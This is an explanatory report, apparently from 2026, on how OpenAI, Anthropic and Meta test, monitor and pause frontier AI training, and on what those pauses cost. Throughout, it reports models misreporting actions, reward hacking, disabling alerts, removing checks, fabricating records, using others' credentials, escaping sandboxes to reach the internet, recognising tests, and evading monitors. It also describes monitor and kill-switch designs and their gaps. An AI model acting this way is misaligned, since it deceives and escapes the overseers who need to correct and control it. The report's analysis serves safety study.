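OpenAI uses three methods to judge whether a model behaves as intended. One is a fixed set of test situations. The tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards (safety reports published with a model) check whether agents get around explicit refusals, hide obstacles from the user, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are good for comparing versions and spotting relapses, but each one tests for a fault that somebody has already thought of.

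That limitation became obvious in July 2026, after OpenAI had given some of its staff a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so good behavior on short tasks is weak evidence that it will behave well on long ones.

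Teams can also watch models at work, which can reveal misunderstandings that no tester would invent. A user told one agent not to send Slack messages, and it disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. If a safeguard blocks an action, researchers also learn less about what the model would have done next. OpenAI adds that its own researchers do unusual work, so findings from internal use may not apply to customers.

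The company also has "auditor" agents search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt to make a failure more likely. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user. An audit can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the auditor deliberately creates unusual conditions. An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring than a clean score on a fixed test, provided the auditor is good enough to catch the model misbehaving.

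OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows what kind of evidence can stop a release. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. It misreported some of its actions and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

To decide this, OpenAI needed to know only that the new version was worse than one already on the market, not how often it would deceive real customers. Fixed tests are well suited to comparing versions. The same kind of evidence would have been much weaker grounds for approval, because the earlier version may not have been safe enough, and a more capable model is more dangerous even if it deceives users just as often.

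### What OpenAI's guidelines require of a training run

The technical part of OpenAI's September guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring for an RL run. The alignment measures are meant to stop a model from learning bad habits. Faulty practice tasks can reward a model for cheating. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends that AI agents and human reviewers check the tasks, and that scoring systems penalise models for exploiting the test environment. A team can report how many tasks it checked and how many it repaired, but it still has to test the model's behaviour because those figures only describe what the model could have learned.

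Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Monitors read this text for signs of trouble, and they can catch a model more easily if it writes down its plan to cheat. Researchers use the term monitorability for how easily monitors can detect such behavior. If graders punish suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. OpenAI has sometimes accidentally let graders see the chain of thought. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company says its evidence made it less worried about those incidents, but it still expects enough pressure of this kind to make monitoring less reliable.

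To test its containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The guidelines recommend using saved versions of the model in training as attackers, after a safety analysis, and attacking every service the model could reach, including a stored copy of web pages. A successful escape gives the company a specific fault to fix, but failed attempts are evidence only about the current attackers, and the training run may soon produce a better one.

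Coverage is the easiest part of monitoring to measure. In August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring rules applied to all RL training and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. But a monitor can cover every run and still miss half the misbehaviour, so the guidelines also call for high recall (catching most of the real cases). Business Standard reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involve agents trying to evade or disable them. The results of these tests are much better evidence than coverage, though their value depends on how closely the simulated incidents resemble real ones.

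The guidelines call for tamper-proof records, which protect the evidence. According to Bu, researchers should respond to a serious incident by changing or removing parts of the training, or rerunning the model from the same point, to work out how the behaviour arose.

Outside evaluators may find flaws that a company's own staff missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Outsiders can also test the steps of an argument. Apollo Research, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can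 elicit subversion, whether models have tried it in internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists these as four separate claims. If all four held, they would be good support for the alignment claim in the example above.

### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. According to OpenAI, newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. OpenAI calls a broader version of this "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model has to do it before it can try to get around a safeguard.

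Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If a team records 3,000 clean runs, only 600 are evidence of how the model acts when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in those situations is 3/600, or 1 in 200, which is five times the limit the team was aiming for. If the model recognises every test and doesn't mention it, the 3,000 clean runs provide no upper bound on how often it misbehaves in real use.

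Researchers at OpenAI compared tests with real use and got a surprising result. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respected warnings, using one of the company's tests and roughly comparable cases from anonymised records of its coding tool, Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | Test | Real use |
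|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models behaved worse in the test. The researchers attribute this to models trying to do what they think the test measures. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because they thought the warning was a trick. The sample was small and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps aren't very reliable. Still, the study casts serious doubt on correcting test scores with a fixed safety margin, because the error can go in either direction.

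The tests remained useful for comparing models, because models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. This supports the kind of comparison OpenAI made when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

A team that tests its model only in realistic everyday conversations could miss the behaviour most likely to appear during an RL run, where almost everything is graded. In an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst practice tasks they could find, and it cheated readily. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet unless researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

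OpenAI's guidelines set blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness, so a run can't continue if the model recognises tests too often. The threshold will be hard to choose. Of the six models, even the one that mentioned being tested least often did so in 57% of the test cases, so a limit of 50% on that test would have blocked them all. A strict limit could also encourage a team to train its model to stop mentioning tests, which would get it through the gate but make it harder to monitor. OpenAI warns that metagaming may disappear from the written reasoning even without such training. It would be safer for a team to lower the number by making its tests more realistic, and to have someone outside the team check how it did so.

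### Who has to prove what

The same results can justify opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove their case. Suppose a team runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the safety reviewers must prove that the model is dangerous, they have no failures to cite, so the run continues. If the team must show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the run has to wait, because 300 tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. The team would need another 2,700 tests with no failures.

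In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, reviewers assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer gives convincing arguments that it isn't. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2024 hypotheticals, a model triggered a threshold once developers could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, even though the model might not have had it. NASA's managers reversed this burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they required engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

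OpenAI applies a similar rule to monitoring decisions that can't wait for a written case. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, Help Net Security reports, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if no one has proved a breach.

No company can prove that a frontier model is completely safe, and a reviewer who demanded such proof would stop all work. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough to show that a model stays within that limit. It makes sense to demand more evidence when a failure would be irreversible. A company might continue a small run on isolated computers after 300 tests without a failure, but demand much more before giving the same model internet access. If the company sets the limit before seeing the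 results, neither the team nor its reviewers can adjust it to get the answer they want.

### The form without the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, the discipline that developed safety cases, argue that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them, so an aircraft's safety depends on careful design throughout, and test flights are just one of many checks. AI researchers have mostly proposed safety cases for deployment, when the model already exists and the developer can only report that its tests found nothing wrong.

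They also find technical mistakes. In one published outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Documents like that can become what assurance specialists call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, across the wider field, new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

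OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism, because they apply during training and cover the practice tasks that shape the model. But a team makes its case for continuing an RL run after the company has already made some of the most important choices. For example, the company might choose a design that performs better but produces reasoning people can't read. This would weaken the monitoring claim in every later safety case, and the RL team could do little about it. Feakins and colleagues want management to consider such risks before development begins. They also object to writing a separate case for each stage, since the stages affect one another.

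The full method may not work much better. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe in them. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing a case for safety harms a developer's judgement and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that wants to launch will look for reasons to believe its own argument, so the outside dissent in OpenAI's guidelines is at least as important as the case itself.

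OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It says each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. Aircraft engineers can reuse much of what they know from earlier wings, but OpenAI says the evidence that gave it confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

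## What happened when AI companies stopped their own work?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held up some of their own work over safety in 2026, but none stopped all its work. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observed in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused only the parts of their work they couldn't yet trust. Anthropic had just released a new model, Fable 5.1, which had probably finished training some time earlier.

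### Anthropic's spring stops

In February, while training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task). The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and it added excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the practice tasks and resumed from a version saved before the model picked up these habits.

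By April the problem had grown. The company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and it discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It then froze changes for a month, though it did not stop all training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the RL environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat.

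Anthropic also delayed releasing Mythos to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of the company.

### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's staff

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff before July tended to look for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models stop. In one case it was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and published the results on a public code-sharing site.

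Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason, which another reviewer might have rated more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

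One of the new safeguards is a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This makes the monitor an advisory gate, since the user, who wants the task finished, can overrule it.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a much larger stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately paused some inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters. The pause covered frontier models in any run that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. OpenAI restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

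The company also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. That monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier RL runs and did not cover some other work with tools.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and wanted evidence from them that the models behaved well and the safeguards worked before it went ahead with its largest planned RL run. The August post gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the condition was. The hold ended on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September.

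### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

On 6 August, while the large run was still on hold, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights.

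Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to more secure environments. But the stop doesn't seem to have delayed the model for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

After Anthropic found that its models had reached real computer systems during tests, it paused cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own evaluations. These evaluations measure how dangerous a model is, so a long pause would have left the company without evidence it needs at its release gates.

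Anthropic restarted its internal tests after adding a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. For outside tests, it asked partners to commit to checking that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, having the model try to escape under close supervision, telling the model plainly what is off limits, and monitoring it in real time. The company said in its 31 August post that outside testing had resumed with these practices in place.

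The pause in training was probably more disruptive. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk RL environments to train unreleased models. It built a similar classifier for them, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the company's disclosure of the pause on 1 September, when most RL had already resumed. Some environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending a better classifier.

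### Three decisions in September

In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The safety case for that run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring did detect the access. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also abandoned the model, although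 the company's scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI decided that before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own systems again to look for others. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then found several, escaping from sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October, with no live internet access for the models in training. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder ways.

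The search also helped people outside the company. OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause counts from the day of the incident. The company stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so work on its other models may have stopped for slightly less time.

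Also in September, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at the release gate, based on tests of how the model behaved. Customers kept access to the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has since published safety reports for a later version, GPT-6.2.

### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Other work continued. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November.

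Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security and alignment work is good enough. The delay wasn't entirely new, since the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing documents in October and gave the theft of weights as the reason.

A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts, so Anthropic probably did move something. Independent evaluators could settle the rest. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. If they have the employee-like access he recommends, they could check both the calendar and the standard.

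The table sets out the stops in roughly the order in which they happened.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking | One RL run, briefly | The same run, from an earlier version | Three days of training discarded | Changes to practice tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty practice tasks | Changes to RL environments | Testing and repairs | About a month | New certificate for each repaired environment |
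| OpenAI, before July | Misbehaviour in internal use | Staff access to a long-running model | Work on safeguards | Not published | Better results when replaying past failures |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Largest planned RL run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August | Evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
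| OpenAI, August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Varied by job | Meeting the standard |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Other evaluations | Over by 31 August | Better isolation, monitoring and partner practices |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks, longer for some | A classifier and, for some, human review |
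| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security testing | 11 days | Gap closed and further attacks on its own systems |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results on alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Release dropped | None known |
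| Anthropic, November | A higher internal standard | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Other research and releases | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic |

The companies have rarely named the people who made these decisions, and mostly use "we" in their announcements. Under OpenAI's framework, its leadership would have had the final say on Astra. On-call staff can pause a single run, but in September they took a long time to do so.

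### Why the September run kept going

OpenAI's monitor flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

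The run therefore continued for up to two hours and 48 minutes after the model got out. The monitor and the reviewer's response account for at most 18 minutes of that, so almost all the delay came after a person knew about the problem.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm had been in force since August. If it applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as allowed. The failed automatic stop may have made things worse, because a run that is still going can look like one the system has cleared. OpenAI's later guideline that a run should pause when nobody acknowledges an alert wouldn't have helped, because someone acknowledged this one almost immediately.

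In this case the model used the extra time only to ask a chatbot questions. The Hugging Face agents also needed a long time to do serious damage. When OpenAI replayed their activity with its newer monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after they escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in even with a three-hour delay. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and a more capable model may need much less than 30 hours.

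### What Control Room changed

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output. OpenAI had already installed it across its research infrastructure. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), when a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. The code attaches that number to every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before responding.

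If a person or a monitor stops the job, Control Room marks the job's number as stopped and rejects all later requests from it. The researcher's code can keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. The same instruction works on every model the job uses.

OpenAI put the control in the software that runs its models because researchers write their own job code and change it often. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company considered such code unsuitable for critical safety protections. In September, the automatic stop failed and staff had to intervene by hand. Control Room doesn't rely on the job's own code to respond correctly to a stop.

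Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds. The system temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, so a stopped job can briefly keep using an old one. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room is also designed to refuse every request if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, until it is working again. In November this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider. This gives research teams a strong reason to keep Control Room working, because their own jobs stop when it fails. The company also checks constantly for models running outside the system.

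CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop the job. If the September incident happened again and the reviewers used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows, stopping the job would take just under 49 minutes instead of nearly three hours. That includes 18 minutes for detection and response and 35 seconds for the shutdown. But if the staff hesitated for two and a half hours again, Control Room would save almost no time. A monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, which would remove the hesitation but stop more harmless jobs.

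OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system, or said how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Cutting off a model's output also may not end a program the model has already started on another machine, so OpenAI still needs sandboxes and network restrictions.

Control Room also works as a safety gate at the start of a job. OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety case, and it links the job's number to that case. This makes it harder for a busy team to start first and do the paperwork later, but it doesn't improve the safety case itself. The September run also had a safety case.

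### Did written rules cause the stops?

The stop on Astra work has the clearest link to a rule that OpenAI wrote in advance. OpenAI slowed development "as required by" its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted when it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level, which was earlier than the rule's wording required.

The rule still left a lot undecided, because OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards for that level in advance. It's also impossible to separate the rule's effect from that of the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier, which had already led the company to halt other work. After such a public failure, OpenAI might have paused Astra even without a framework.

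The break-in led to stops that no published threshold required. OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. Anthropic's summer pauses also followed incidents, and OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after seeing it misbehave. In each case, leaders decided how much to stop after looking at what had happened.

The September pause was partly based on rules. OpenAI had written down the conditions that had to be true for the run to be safe, and one turned out to be false, which gave staff a definite reason to end the run. OpenAI later used its judgement in deciding to halt work on other models. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour set no threshold.

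Anthropic's delay to pretraining was voluntary. By then, its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contained the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and no incident had forced the company to raise its standard. Anthropic deserves credit for raising it, although its leaders could also lower it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that companies should, by choice or because they have to, give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) responds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. Both points seem right. Most of the 2026 stops ended when the company believed it had met a condition, which is better than waiting for an arbitrary date, but the company nearly always made that judgment itself.

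Anthropic has since adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work, and some research could reasonably go in either category. Still, the rule applies before anything has gone wrong, and staff can plan for it.

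### What blocked teams did while they waited

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a stop can shift capability teams to safety work. During the April freeze, the people who owned the practice tasks had to test and fix them. Before it announced the delay to pretraining, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and inference. At the time of the announcement, it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the transferred staff fixed.

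In both cases managers told people what to work on, so neither shows that a block alone would have led teams to offer help. Anthropic described the new classifier in its account of the summer RL pause but did not say whether the blocked researchers helped build it.

OpenAI has said less about who did what. Securing its research environments took substantial engineering work, and its AI agents helped search for flaws during the September pause. The company hasn't explained whether researchers whose training runs had stopped helped with this work, worked on other projects or waited.

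Some safety researchers also had to wait, because they need the same models and computers as everyone else. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure environments first, so these researchers could resume work before the teams whose runs depended on their results.

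## What do gates cost in time, computing power and money?

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure for either. Gates can delay releases, leave researchers and chips idle or doing less useful work, use compute and staff time for the checks themselves, and let rivals pull ahead. These effects can occur separately. Monitoring, for example, uses compute even if it never stops a job.

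### Later releases

A two-week pause in training can delay a release by less than two weeks, or not at all. Suppose a model needs three more weeks of RL and its launch safeguards need six. A two-week pause in RL wouldn't delay the release, because RL would still finish a week before the safeguards. If RL needed six weeks and the safeguards three, the pause would delay the release by the full two weeks.

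An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly because the company spent extra time on launch safety. OpenAI never published the original date, so the length of the delay is unclear. In November the company said more generally that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it didn't say by how much.

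### Research that has to wait

During a pause, a company still has to pay for the chips it has agreed to rent. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, once all the capacity is available. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity idle for two weeks, Anthropic would pay about $143 million for the unused capacity.

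A well-run company would rarely leave chips idle, because it can use them to serve customers, run safety tests or train smaller models, as OpenAI did in August. It therefore loses the difference in value between the blocked work and whatever replaces it. Neither company has published an estimate of that difference.

Restrictions can also slow research without stopping it. OpenAI's staff use its newest models in their own work, so withdrawing the long-running model from them probably slowed other projects. An employee who posts as roon said the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. When OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Researchers use small experiments to decide what to try next, so the effects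 of delaying them may not appear until months later.

### Compute and staff for the checks

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If the company has a fixed number of chips, each unit of work now needs 1.2 units of compute, and the chips can do less of it:

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83

Throughput falls to about 83% of its former level, and a job that used to take 30 days takes 36.

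The 20% figure applies only to the compute used for inference, when the model attempts its tasks. An RL run also uses compute to update the model, so if inference accounted for 60% of a run, the overhead for the whole run would be 12%, and throughput would fall to about 89%. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. It hasn't said what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so nobody outside can calculate the overhead for the company as a whole. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, so it must accept slower research, buy more chips or spend less on something else.

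OpenAI limits monitoring overhead by using larger models mainly on activity that its cheap detectors have flagged. Frontier RL runs skip this screening and go straight to a fuller review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, so they probably cost more than average to monitor. A company may also use extra inference compute, on top of what the monitors use, to make the model itself easier to oversee. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this a "monitorability tax".

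Staff time is probably cheaper than compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August slowdown, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many hours its checks take. As a rough guide, suppose each of the 150 product engineers whom Anthropic transferred in April cost $1 million a year and stayed away for three months. Together they would cost $37.5 million, or about nine hours of the SpaceXAI bill at its full rate. The features they would otherwise have built may have been worth much more.

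### Ground lost to rivals

Around the end of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training, as OpenAI had. In mid-August, OpenAI had seemed to be slowing down alone. Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, and Axios had suggested that the two companies' release schedules might diverge as both prepared to go public.

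The summer pauses did no obvious damage to OpenAI's revenue. It rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while Anthropic's rose about 47%, to $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the growth rates are more comparable than the totals. Any effect of the pauses might come later, because customers were mostly paying for models that OpenAI had finished before them.

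OpenAI's results were weaker in the autumn. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in late September could have contributed, but OpenAI had also cut prices aggressively and Anthropic had released new models. No published figure separates these possible causes.

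### When is a delay worth it?

A company can compare the cost of a delay with the harm it might prevent. The following example uses a company of OpenAI's size, but the other numbers are guesses.

Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year and a new model would add 5% to that. A two-week delay costs:

$50 billion × 0.05 × 2/52 ≈ $96 million

Now suppose that releasing the model immediately might cause a $10 billion harm, and that two weeks of extra work would make this less likely. The delay pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the harm by more than:

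$96 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.96 percentage points

A fall from 3% to 2% would be just enough to break even. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that earlier press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and that the figure was later revised to $50 billion, partly because of a difference in accounting. At $70 billion, the delay would cost about $135 million and the break-even point would be 1.35 percentage points.

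The profit lost to a delay also depends on what the new model costs to run. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. If half the new model's extra revenue went on running it, the delay would cost $48 million in profit and the break-even point would fall to 0.48 points. But if a rival used those two weeks to win customers worth $1 billion in later years, the cost would rise to about $1.1 billion and the break-even point to about 11 points. An executive's answer therefore depends heavily on whether they expect to lose customers permanently or only two weeks' sales.

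The size of the harm matters just as much, and so does the share of it that the company would have to pay. With the original $96 million delay, the chance of harm would have to fall by at least this much:

| Size of harm | If the company bears all of it | If the company bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9.6 percentage points | 96 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.96 points | 9.6 points |
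| $100 billion | 0.096 points | 0.96 points |

If the company expects to pay only a tenth of a $1 billion harm, it would lose money by waiting unless the delay prevented an almost certain disaster. The people who would pay the other nine-tenths should want it to wait even if that reduced the risk by much less. This gap is wider for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

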